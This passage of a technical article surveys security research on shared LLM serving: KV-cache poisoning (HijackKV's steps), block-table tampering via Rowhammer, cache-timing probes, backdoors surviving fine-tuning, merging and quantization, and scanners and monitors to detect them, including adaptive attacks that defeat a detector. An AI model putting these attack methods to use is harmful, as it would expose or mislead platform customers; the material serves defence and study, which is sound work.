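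The FAQ's keys and values still depend on the text that came before it when the engine first computed them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, used this to build an attack that needs only ordinary requests:

1. The attacker runs a search program on a local copy of a model to find a short string of tokens that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer.
2. The attacker sends the platform this string followed by the FAQ.
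3. The engine caches the FAQ's values, which now carry the string's influence.
4. Tom asks a question about the FAQ. The engine reuses the cached values, and the model gives him the attacker's answer.

Tom's prompt contains no malicious text, so a filter that reads prompts would find nothing wrong with it.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. They report an average success rate of 94%, which matches the share of answers that changed in any way. The models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

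The attack was much weaker when the attacker didn't have a copy of the target model. Strings built on Llama-3.1-8B made six other models give the attacker's chosen answer in 9% to 46% of cases, and often changed the answer to something else instead. This transfer between models doesn't extend the reach of a poisoned block, because the attacker has to submit the string to each model separately.

Position-independent systems usually recompute 10% to 20% of the reused values to keep answers accurate. When Zhang and colleagues raised this to 50% on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack still succeeded in 31% to 49% of cases. Recomputing 80% cut the success rate to about 12% but gave up most of the time the cache was meant to save.

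On a real platform, the poisoned copy would have to enter the cache before a harmless one and stay there until the victim's request arrived. The main experiments assumed both. The researchers expect the attack to work best on moderately shared material, such as internal documents and code, because a very popular FAQ is probably cached already and users may never ask about an obscure one. They ran all their tests offline, so the success rates don't show how often an attacker would get a poisoned copy into a busy cache.

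### BlockJack: reading someone else's block

An engine stores a request's cache blocks wherever memory is free and records their locations in a block table. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, November 2026) showed that changing one number in this table can make a request read another customer's block. The change leaves the model's weights and the cached values intact.

If the attacker changes an entry for their own request, the model may reveal the victim's text. In one test, an attacker who asked about flu received advice on treating stage 2 lung cancer, the victim's diagnosis. If the attacker changes the victim's entry instead, the model answers the victim using the attacker's text, so a person with crushing chest pain could receive advice meant for someone with mild discomfort after a meal.

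The researchers first simulated these faults in software on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and all seven revealed the victim's text. To study altered answers, they used 248 medical scenarios and had five other language models judge the results. In 5.2% to 41.1% of scenarios, the altered answer recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question.

That range partly reflects disagreement between the judges. For Llama-3.2-1B alone, the rate was 5.2% according to one judge and 31.9% according to another. The experiment shows that dangerous answers can result, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

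Wang and colleagues also carried out the attack with real Rowhammer on a desktop computer whose memory they knew to be vulnerable. The computer ran vLLM on its CPU, not on a GPU. They limited each attempt to 90 minutes, and obtained the victim's text in three of ten attempts and altered the victim's answer in eight of ten.

The researchers relied on access that an ordinary tenant wouldn't have. They used a kernel module, which is software with full control of the operating system, to move the block table to a weak spot in memory, and they paused the engine during each attack. Without the module, they managed to move the table in only 36 of 302 attempts, and each attempt took several minutes. They left a full attack on GPU memory to future work.

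The attacker also needs to know the number of the victim's block. A newly started engine assigns blocks in order, so the attacker can predict the number. Once the engine has used every block, the attacker may have to guess, and could expose a random customer's text or achieve nothing.

vLLM's developers confirmed BlockJack as a vulnerability a week after Wang and colleagues reported it in September 2026. They may have taken it more seriously than the earlier bit-flip report because it can put one customer's private text in another's answer.

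### What response times reveal

Response times can leak information even when every cache block is intact. An attacker can test whether someone has recently sent a particular text by sending the same text and timing the first token of the answer.

An attacker who knows nothing about a 16-token block of a cached prompt has about 10^83 possibilities to try. But many business applications build their prompts from templates. Addagada gives the example of a bank prompt that asks for the transactions of a particular account. The attacker may know everything except the account number, and a single request can test whether the prompt with a given number is in the cache.

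Delaying fast answers until they look like slow ones doesn't prevent this if it hides only the timing of the attacker's test request, or probe. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, November 2026) showed that later requests also finish sooner, because the engine reaches them earlier when it skips cached work. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a 1,024-token match made all 16 requests queued behind the probe finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

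Each of the 16 requests queued behind the probe gained the full time saving. The attacker can send those requests too and time them instead of the probe, so hiding the probe's timing does not prevent the attack.

Sun and Xiao measured accuracy as the chance that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is cached, minus the chance of the same answer when it isn't, so a perfect attack scores 1. They replayed traffic from a real service on one server. The attack scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more when the server ran at no more than half its capacity. At three-quarters of capacity, the score fell as low as 0.66 because the engine had often discarded the victim's cached blocks before the attacker's probe arrived. They didn't test any commercial service.

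An attacker who tries many guesses would still get false positives. Sun and Xiao calculate that if one guess in 100 is in the cache, a positive result is correct at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum drops to 14%.

Random delays can hide the difference, but only if they are very long. On an idle server, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time saved by a cache hit before the attack scored as low as 0.1. For a saving of 69 milliseconds, this would add an average of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to every response, and customers would be better off with no shared cache. Looking for bursts of short requests is an unreliable way to detect the attack, because a customer who sorts documents in batches can produce the same pattern.

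### Separating customers

The strongest protection is to give each customer a separate engine with its own memory pool. Customers then share no cached text that an attacker could poison or probe through timing, and a changed block-table entry can point only to the same customer's blocks. The platform loses the savings from sharing hardware.

A cheaper option is to keep one engine but stop customers from reusing each other's blocks. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that separating every user's cache raised the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The slowdown depends on how much users' prompts overlap. In the three datasets they examined, the share of cached text that different users could reuse ranged from 9% to 63%.

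An engine can achieve this separation by adding a salt, a secret value for each customer, to the first hash:

**h_0 = H(salt, tokens of block 0)**

Every later hash then also differs, so Tom's guess can never match Maria's blocks. vLLM already supports salts. A position-independent cache doesn't chain its hashes, so it would need to add the salt to every passage's key to stop HijackKV. A salt can't stop BlockJack, which changes the block table after the engine has found the right blocks.

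Salts also fail if the engine can't tell users apart. A gateway may send all its users' requests through a single account, and the engine would then give them all the same salt. Sun and Xiao recommend that the gateway pass on a separate key for each group of users who trust one another.

### Sharing only some of the cache

Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts start to differ, so customers can still share the system prompt. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate falls to 63%. Both figures were calculated, not measured on a working system. An attacker could still find out that someone had used a particular system prompt.

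SafeKV, Chu and colleagues' system, decides whether to share each block of the cache between users. It first treats every new block as private. Pattern rules look for obvious personal details such as phone numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious ones, and the served model reviews the uncertain cases. SafeKV shares the blocks that pass, and makes them private again if their pattern of use looks suspicious.

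In tests, SafeKV prevented the timing attack more than 94% of the time on average. It also reduced the extra wait for the first token that full separation causes by up to 40.58%. However, text with no personal details can still be revealing. If Maria's question makes the application fetch a public page about bankruptcy, an attacker who detects that page in the cache learns something about her question. SafeKV's privacy checks wouldn't help against HijackKV either, because a company FAQ contains nothing private and would probably pass them.

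### Checking the cache for damage

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose that the engine calculate a checksum, a hash of a block's stored values, when it first saves the block. The engine would recalculate the checksum before each reuse and discard the block if the two values don't match. The check caught all 120 bit flips in their test, with no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests. A flip that happens just after a check can still affect the current batch of requests, but not later ones.

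The checksum caused no measurable slowdown, but the test computer's processors shared one memory and handled one request at a time. On a server with a separate GPU, each check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block out of the GPU's memory. A 2,000-token prompt has 125 blocks, so checking it would copy about 280 megabytes.

A checksum can't detect HijackKV, because the engine itself computed the poisoned values and saved a matching checksum. It can't detect BlockJack either, because the contents of both customers' blocks are unchanged. The developers of vLLM and another engine, Sonar, wrote patches against BlockJack that keep a second record of which blocks belong to each request. The engine checks the block table against this record before using the table. Both patches stopped every corrupted entry that Wang and colleagues tried. The extra checks slow the engine down, but the researchers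 don't say by how much.

An operator could look for poisoned blocks by rerunning some prompts with the cache off and comparing the answers. This would work poorly with position-independent caching, which causes errors even without an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reusing cached passages without recomputation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 73% to 58%.

The table summarises how well each defence protects one customer from another.

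| Defence | Bit flips in shared blocks | HijackKV | BlockJack | Timing leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate engines | Limits damage to one customer | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Idle hardware and no shared processing |
| Salt for each customer | Limits damage to one customer | Stops it if every passage's key includes the salt | No protection | Stops it | Slower first tokens |
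| Selective sharing | Protects only private blocks | Little protection | No protection | Protects text judged private | Privacy checks and some lost reuse |
| Checksums on blocks | Limits damage to one batch | No protection | No protection | No protection | Copying data for each check |
| Block-table validation | No protection | No protection | Stops it | No protection | Some slowdown |

Most platforms should probably start with salts, because timing attacks and HijackKV need only ordinary requests. A platform that doesn't use position-independent caching between customers is already safe from HijackKV. The other two attacks need memory vulnerable to Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory makes them harder, though researchers have found ways around it. Many GPUs come with it turned off. Turning it on also gives operators a count of corrected errors, and a sudden rise could indicate a Rowhammer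 attack.

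## How a flaw in a base model passes to models built on it

A flaw in a base model can last for years and reach many models, whereas a corrupted cache block affects one model, and only until the engine discards the block. The flaw persists and spreads because developers copy the base model, change it and publish the result for others to build on. If the tax model's developer started from a popular open model, her model may have inherited its flaws.

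Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from hidden behaviour in its weights. The code and the behaviour reach models built on it in different ways.

If a base model is a pickle file containing harmful code, the code runs on a developer's computer when she loads the file. The code doesn't normally end up in the model she builds, because the library saves her model by writing a new file from the objects in memory. Harmful code does pass on when she copies files containing it unchanged from the base model, such as custom Python code or a chat template. If she saves her model in pickle rather than safetensors, her users also need a loader that can run code, which anyone who later tampers with her file can exploit.

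A backdoor in the weights can pass on in any format, because her training started from the base's numbers.

### What flagged models passed on

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanners had flagged. They searched GitHub for code that mentioned the models, and used the ancestry that developers declare on Hugging Face to find their parents and derivatives.

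| Where flagged models turned up | Count |
|---|---:|
| Flagged models with at least one derivative | 136 |
| Derivatives of those models | 419 |
| Derivatives that were also flagged | 43 |
| Flagged models with a flagged parent | 57 |
| Hosted applications that used a flagged model | 1,239 |
| GitHub repositories that mentioned one | 5,040 |

Less than 1% of the flagged models had any declared derivatives, and four of them accounted for 206 of the 419 derivatives. The image-recognition model YOLO11 alone had 100. A hub could therefore start reducing inherited risk with just a few models.

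As in Protect AI's earlier counts, a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was one Hugging Face made for testing software. Nguyen and colleagues describe their counts as potential exposure, not confirmed attacks.

Declared ancestry is also incomplete, since developers can omit the label. The study's data may have such gaps. It counts 43 flagged derivatives but 57 flagged models with a flagged parent. These should be the same models, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

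A fine-tuned model can inherit its base model's file format. Developers had fine-tuned one popular text classifier, whose pickle file the scanner had flagged, into 24 other models. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, and Hugging Face hadn't scanned most of the other 20.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at what developers do with flagged models. They traced each model's name through 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and extracted 195 recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of a signature, a hash or the model's origin. Some included a condition before the loading step, but only to choose which model to load or whether to download it again. The method picks out the most common patterns for each library, so it would miss a check that only a few developers had written.

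In the same files, the researchers found 533 places where code loaded a model flagged for unsafe deserialization in a way that could trigger the flaw. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had turned a safeguard off or left the setting out. The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger, given PyTorch's newer default.

### Why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning

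Fine-tuning shows a model many examples and adjusts its weights to make the desired answers more likely. If the examples are tax questions, they won't contain the secret trigger for an attacker's backdoor, so the backdoor's wrong answer never comes up during training and nothing directly corrects it. The backdoor weakens only if the adjustments happen to change the weights it depends on.

Whether a flaw in a base model passes to the models built on it varies a great deal, even among models built from the same base. *Patronus* (2025) includes a test in which researchers planted a backdoor in a language model with a known attack, NeuBA, and then fine-tuned the model for nine tasks. The table shows six of them. The clean-base column is there for comparison, because the trigger text sometimes changes the answer of a model with no backdoor too.

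| Task after fine-tuning | Attack success, clean base | Attack success, backdoored base |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2) | 8% | 76% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDB) | 9% | 11% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 31% | 88% |
| Spam email (Enron) | 0.4% | 31% |
| News topics (AG News) | 6% | 35% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 12% | 24% |

The backdoor had almost no effect on long film reviews but worked three times out of four on short ones, perhaps because a trigger has less influence in a longer text. On all nine tasks, the backdoored models' ordinary accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the clean models', so a developer who tested only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

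*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested an unusual trigger, the length of the input. When the input was long enough, the model output its system prompt. The researchers planted this behaviour with programming examples, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The attack still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean base.

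The strength of the later training also matters. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Before further training, the attack succeeded every time. After 25 passes of fine-tuning on clean data, it still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time at the two lower learning rates tested (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment). At the highest rate, success fell to 33%, 69% or 0%, depending on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. A little weight decay preserved more of the backdoor than none. With 100 test questions per setting, I expect some noise, but not enough to explain that gap.

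Image classifiers give equally mixed results. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes fine-tuning the final layers of several backdoored models on a small set of clean images. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on one model that recognised everyday objects, but its success rate fell from 75.0% to 4.9% on a model of the same type that recognised traffic signs. Accuracy on ordinary images can recover much sooner than a backdoor fades. In one case, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass through the data, close to a clean model's 80.2%, while the backdoor remained almost fully effective.

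Derivatives can inherit weaknesses that no attacker planted. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on prompts designed to get around a base model's safety training. These prompts worked better on the base model's derivatives than prompts designed on unrelated models did.

### Merging and compression

Developers also make new models by merging existing ones. The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models with the same structure:

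**merged weights = (1 − α) × weights of model A + α × weights of model B**

If only model B has a backdoor and α is 0.5, the merge halves the changes that created it. *BadJudge* (2025) gives this dilution as the reason merging can work as a defence, and cites earlier experiments in which it did.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a backdoor in a Qwen-3.5-9B model that succeeded 92% to 96% of the time after the model was merged with an ordinary coding model. The backdoor never worked before the merge, so testing each parent model separately would have missed it.

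Backdoors can also survive compression. Serving platforms often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which rounds every number slightly. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that backdoors still succeeded more than 99% of the time after compression to 8 bits. Every defence tested failed on the 8-bit models, and at 4 bits the defences' results depended on the dataset. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) covers backdoors that become active only when someone compresses the model, so a clean result at full precision is weak evidence that the compressed copy users reach is safe.

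Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, helped more in the *Patronus* tests. It cut the attack success rate from 76% to 15% on short film reviews, but only from 88% to 55% on offensive posts, where the rate for clean models was 31%.

A backdoor can also occupy a tiny part of a model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2, or roughly 5,600 of 2.78 billion, to make it produce a chosen word in response to a trigger. The change took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. The backdoor still worked after 1% of the weights were removed. Adding it was easy, but the experiment doesn't show how far it would spread, and Tanveer warns against assuming that such a small change would survive fine-tuning or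 merging.

### One base model serving many adapters

A platform with 60 customers who have each adapted the same base model doesn't need 60 full copies. It can keep one copy in memory and add each customer's adapter as requests arrive. For a request from customer i, one step of the calculation is:

**output = W x + B_i A_i x**

W is a table of the base model's weights, x is the input to that step, and A_i and B_i are the two small tables in the customer's adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. A typical small adapter adds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

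Every customer's request passes through the same W, so a backdoor in W is present for all 60 customers, although an adapter may happen to weaken its effect. The fine-tuning results above suggest that the backdoor would work well for some customers and poorly for others. Those experiments tested derivatives one at a time, so they don't show how many of the 60 would be affected.

A shared base is riskier than separate copies because later changes to it affect every model that depends on it. A fully fine-tuned model is built from a copy of the base's weights, so altering the base after the copy is made doesn't affect that model. An adapter runs on whatever base the server has loaded, so someone who replaces W changes the model for all 60 customers at once without touching their files.

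The same arrangement makes repair quicker, because the operator can replace the bad base once instead of rebuilding 60 models. But the operator then has to retest each adapter, since its developer trained it to work with the old weights.

A malicious adapter reaches only the requests that use it, and the operator can detach it. Tanveer points out that a flaw in the base weights may not be in a separate part that the operator can remove. The same is true of an adapter that a developer has permanently merged into the base.

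Adapters are small, but they are still hard to check automatically. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews programs that try to identify poisoned adapters from their weights alone. One method needed 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters as training examples for each base model. On a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

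### Reconstructing missing ancestry

A platform needs to know which model came from which to find the models that may have inherited a flaw. Ogawa and colleagues note that base-model labels on hubs are optional and unverified. Their method, TRACE, infers the family tree from how well each model predicts certain texts.

It uses log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a model considers a given answer. Fine-tuning on summaries raises a model's log-likelihood on summaries, and any model built from it tends to keep some of that increase. TRACE works in four steps:

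1. It gives every model the same examples from each task that developers might have used for fine-tuning.
2. For each pair of models, it calculates how much better or worse the possible child does than the possible parent on each task. Ogawa and colleagues write this difference as δ.
3. It scores the pair. A real parent and child should differ on only one task, the one used to train the child.
4. It chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

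The score for a possible parent f and child m is:

**s(f → m) = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, size of the most negative δ)**

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a base model to write summaries, and the tax developer then fine-tuned the result. The differences below are invented.

| Possible parent → child | Tax δ | Summary δ | Translation δ | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summary model → tax model | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.75 |
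| Base → tax model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tax model → summary model | −0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.75 |

The correct pair scores highest. The base model scores lower as a parent because the tax model improves on it at two tasks, which suggests that another model came between them. The reversed pair gets a negative score because the supposed child is worse at tax questions.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees, each with seven or nine models, from two Llama models and a Qwen model. With the training examples, TRACE identified the right parent 74% of the time. With other examples of the same tasks, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for a simpler method based on similar outputs. The 56% figure is more realistic because someone tracing a flaw through other people's models would rarely have the training examples.

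TRACE did much worse on some trees. Without the training examples, it found only 23% of parents in trees built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while assuming that every model came directly from the base would have been right 33% of the time.

The method also needs a complete set of models and a list of every task used to train them. It can't handle merged models, which have more than one parent. In the main results, the verifier already knows which model is the original base. When Ogawa and colleagues also had to infer the base, without the training examples, they got it right in 15 of 25 trees.

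A public hub holds its models' weights, so it can usually do better than TRACE by measuring the distance between one model's weights and another's. In the same experiments, this method found every parent–child link but did not identify which model was the parent. TRACE is more useful for models that outsiders can reach only through a service, provided the service returns log-likelihoods.

Misidentifying a model's parent sometimes matters less than TRACE's accuracy figures suggest. If the original base model is compromised, every model in the tree is suspect, however TRACE arranges them. The arrangement matters when the flaw began in a later model, because models on other branches should then be safe.

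### Finding a backdoor by comparing a model with its base

Knowing a model's parent also helps with detection. Subtracting the parent's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed, and a backdoor added during fine-tuning must be somewhere in that difference.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitor a running model using the difference between its fine-tuned weights and those of its base model. For two weight matrices in each layer, they calculate the 20 directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. They then record how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction. A request that activates a direction outside the recorded range triggers an alert.

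Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on language models trained to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. It flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered responses in eight of nine set-ups, and 67% in the ninth. They think the ninth rate was lower because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations they had used to define normal behaviour. Detection was much better in a repeat with different trigger words.

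False alarms stayed below 1%, but even a 0.5% rate would produce 5,000 a day on a platform that handles a million daily requests. The method also raises an alert only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't rule out a backdoor before a model is released.

Khilar's method is designed to identify the trigger from the weights in advance. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's early layers for each token in the vocabulary, then compares the results with those from several clean fine-tunes of the same base. Without this comparison, the token ranking mostly reflects quirks of the base. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

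The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, on two models with well under a billion parameters. But Khilar also built attacks that assumed the attacker knew how the method worked, and some defeated it every time without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger also doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

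Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar quotes *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### When the base itself is compromised

Comparison with the base fails if the backdoor was already there. Let b be the changes that planted a backdoor in the base, and t the changes from training on tax questions:

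**base = clean weights + b**

**tax model = clean weights + b + t**

**tax model − base = t**

Comparing a model with its parent shows only the differences between them, so it doesn't reveal a backdoor they share. A platform could compare all 60 derivatives with their parent and find nothing suspicious, even though all 61 models it serves have the backdoor.

If the suspect base is a re-upload of a well-known model, the platform can compare it with the original publisher's copy. But if the original publisher planted the backdoor, or an attacker poisoned the publisher's training data, there may be no clean copy. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method without subtracting a base, and it worked perfectly on some models but little better than chance on others.

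A scanner from Microsoft looks for signs of a backdoor using only the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests whether any of them changes the model's internal activity and answers as a trigger would.

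The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

It's also designed mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a text, in this case an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

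Tanveer's scanner, which can also work without a clean base, identified four of five backdoored models. But it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it would not help a platform decide which base models are safe to offer.

A platform should probably scan a base model before the models built on it, because later training may blur the memorised examples without removing the backdoor. Even much better scanners would have limits. According to Khilar, cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of neural network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proofs don't cover an attacker who has to install the backdoor by training on poisoned examples, and there is some theoretical reason to think such backdoors are easier to detect.

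## Detecting a common cause behind changes in many models

An attacker who tampers with a shared engine may change the answers of dozens of models, each by too little for anyone watching a single model to notice. Scanning the models' weights can't reveal the fault, because it is in the engine that runs them. The operator has a better chance of finding the attack by looking at all the models together.

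Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, though no attack caused it. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

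By then two more faults had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could drop the most likely next token. Together the three faults affected at least four models, possibly five.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different machines at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect the increase to the load-balancing change. An attack on shared software could be just as hard to recognise.

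### Checking files and repeating prompts

The simplest check is to compare hashes. When the operator approves a model, it records hashes of the weights, tokenizer, configuration file and chat template. It rehashes the stored files at regular intervals and hashes the model whenever an engine loads it. Some engines compress or split weights as they load them, so the operator needs a separate hash for each converted form.

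Operators also need to monitor the list of approved versions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends an alert when someone moves a test model into production without authorisation. A hash check could miss this because the test model may have its own valid hash.

Matching hashes don't rule out a compromised engine, so the operator also has to examine the answers, for example by sending the same prompts again and again. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that does this every few hours. Each round consists of 800 requests for very short answers. The monitor converts every answer into a list of numbers, then compares the new answers to each prompt with the old ones:

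**distance = 2 × average gap between old and new answers − average gap among old answers − average gap among new answers**

If nothing has changed, new answers differ from old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other, and the distance is close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the monitor pools the old and new answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a distance at least as large.

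Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on a model they ran themselves. When they switched to a different model family, a newer version, a different engine or a compressed copy, the monitor detected the change in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

Better prompts greatly reduce the number of requests this takes. At temperature zero, an engine always picks the most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token even after a slight change to the model. A few prompts leave two tokens almost tied, and a tiny change to the model can switch which one the engine picks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs. Its method finds five for each model, records 50 answers to each as a baseline, and then requires only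 three new answers per prompt for each check.

Researchers used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer particular models) once a day for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. A public change log confirmed that one of these was the provider Together AI replacing a Mistral model with a different one. Two other providers' copies of a DeepSeek model also changed, perhaps because of a replacement that Together AI had announced for the same model. Monitoring each endpoint separately would not have suggested that connection.

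The operator of a large platform has to find new border inputs for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work on a different model. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, researchers found no border inputs for about a fifth of them.

### Watching token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These can reveal a change even when the answer stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints a single letter, "x", and requested one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because an engine computes each request alongside others. The method therefore averages several replies:

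**change = average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|**

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. It requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter provided. An operator can read these probabilities inside its own engines, so this limit mainly affects outsiders.

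The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked providers about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

All these methods compare a service with its own past, so they miss tampering that began before the baseline. An operator can avoid this by running a trusted copy of the model on a separate machine.

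Two honest copies can give different answers because engines choose tokens partly at random. But the engine's random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the trusted copy can use the same one. For each possible token, the engine adds random noise to the model's score, and then it chooses the token with the highest total:

**total = model's score + temperature × noise**

**divergence = highest total in the trusted copy − trusted copy's total for the token the service chose**

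If both copies choose the same token, the divergence is zero. Suppose the trusted copy gives "deductible" a total of 12.4 and "taxable" 9.1. If the service returns "taxable", the divergence is 3.3, which is much more suspicious than choosing a token that was nearly tied for first place.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched when both sides used the same seed. Their method detected 4-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the KV cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

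Harmless differences between processors can hide small faults. When the researchers accepted answers from two types of GPU as honest, the basic method couldn't reliably detect the two smallest faults in one of their models. In one of these faults, the engine chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large divergences restored good detection. An operator can also run the trusted copy on the same type of processor as the service, which most customers can't do because they don't know what the service runs on.

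### Testing whether a service runs the promised model

Much of the research on comparing answers grew out of concern that a provider could advertise an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. The tests also help against intruders, who could make the same swap from inside a platform's control systems.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. They used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1.

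An intruder or a dishonest provider might replace only some of the answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied services that send a small share of requests to a substitute model. They adapted *Model Equality Testing* and another earlier test to tolerate differences in settings among honest providers, such as temperature. With 200 requests, neither adapted test ever detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers.

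One test uses a trusted copy of the promised model to calculate how surprising each of the service's answers is. It adjusts for the service's overall temperature and counts the answers that are still very surprising. In the main experiments, the test flagged a service if this count exceeded a limit of five to eight out of 200 answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

The table shows how often the test detected a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but replaced 10% of the answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

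| Substitute | Answers | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Short | 47% | 73% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | Short | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | Long | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | Long | 1% | 0% | 0% |

More requests usually improve detection, but they made no difference in the last row. The same older model was fairly easy to detect from one provider and almost undetectable from another, so a good average result doesn't guarantee that the test will catch a particular substitute.

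The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. However, one endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. The test might therefore also alert a platform when an attacker secretly edits a system prompt.

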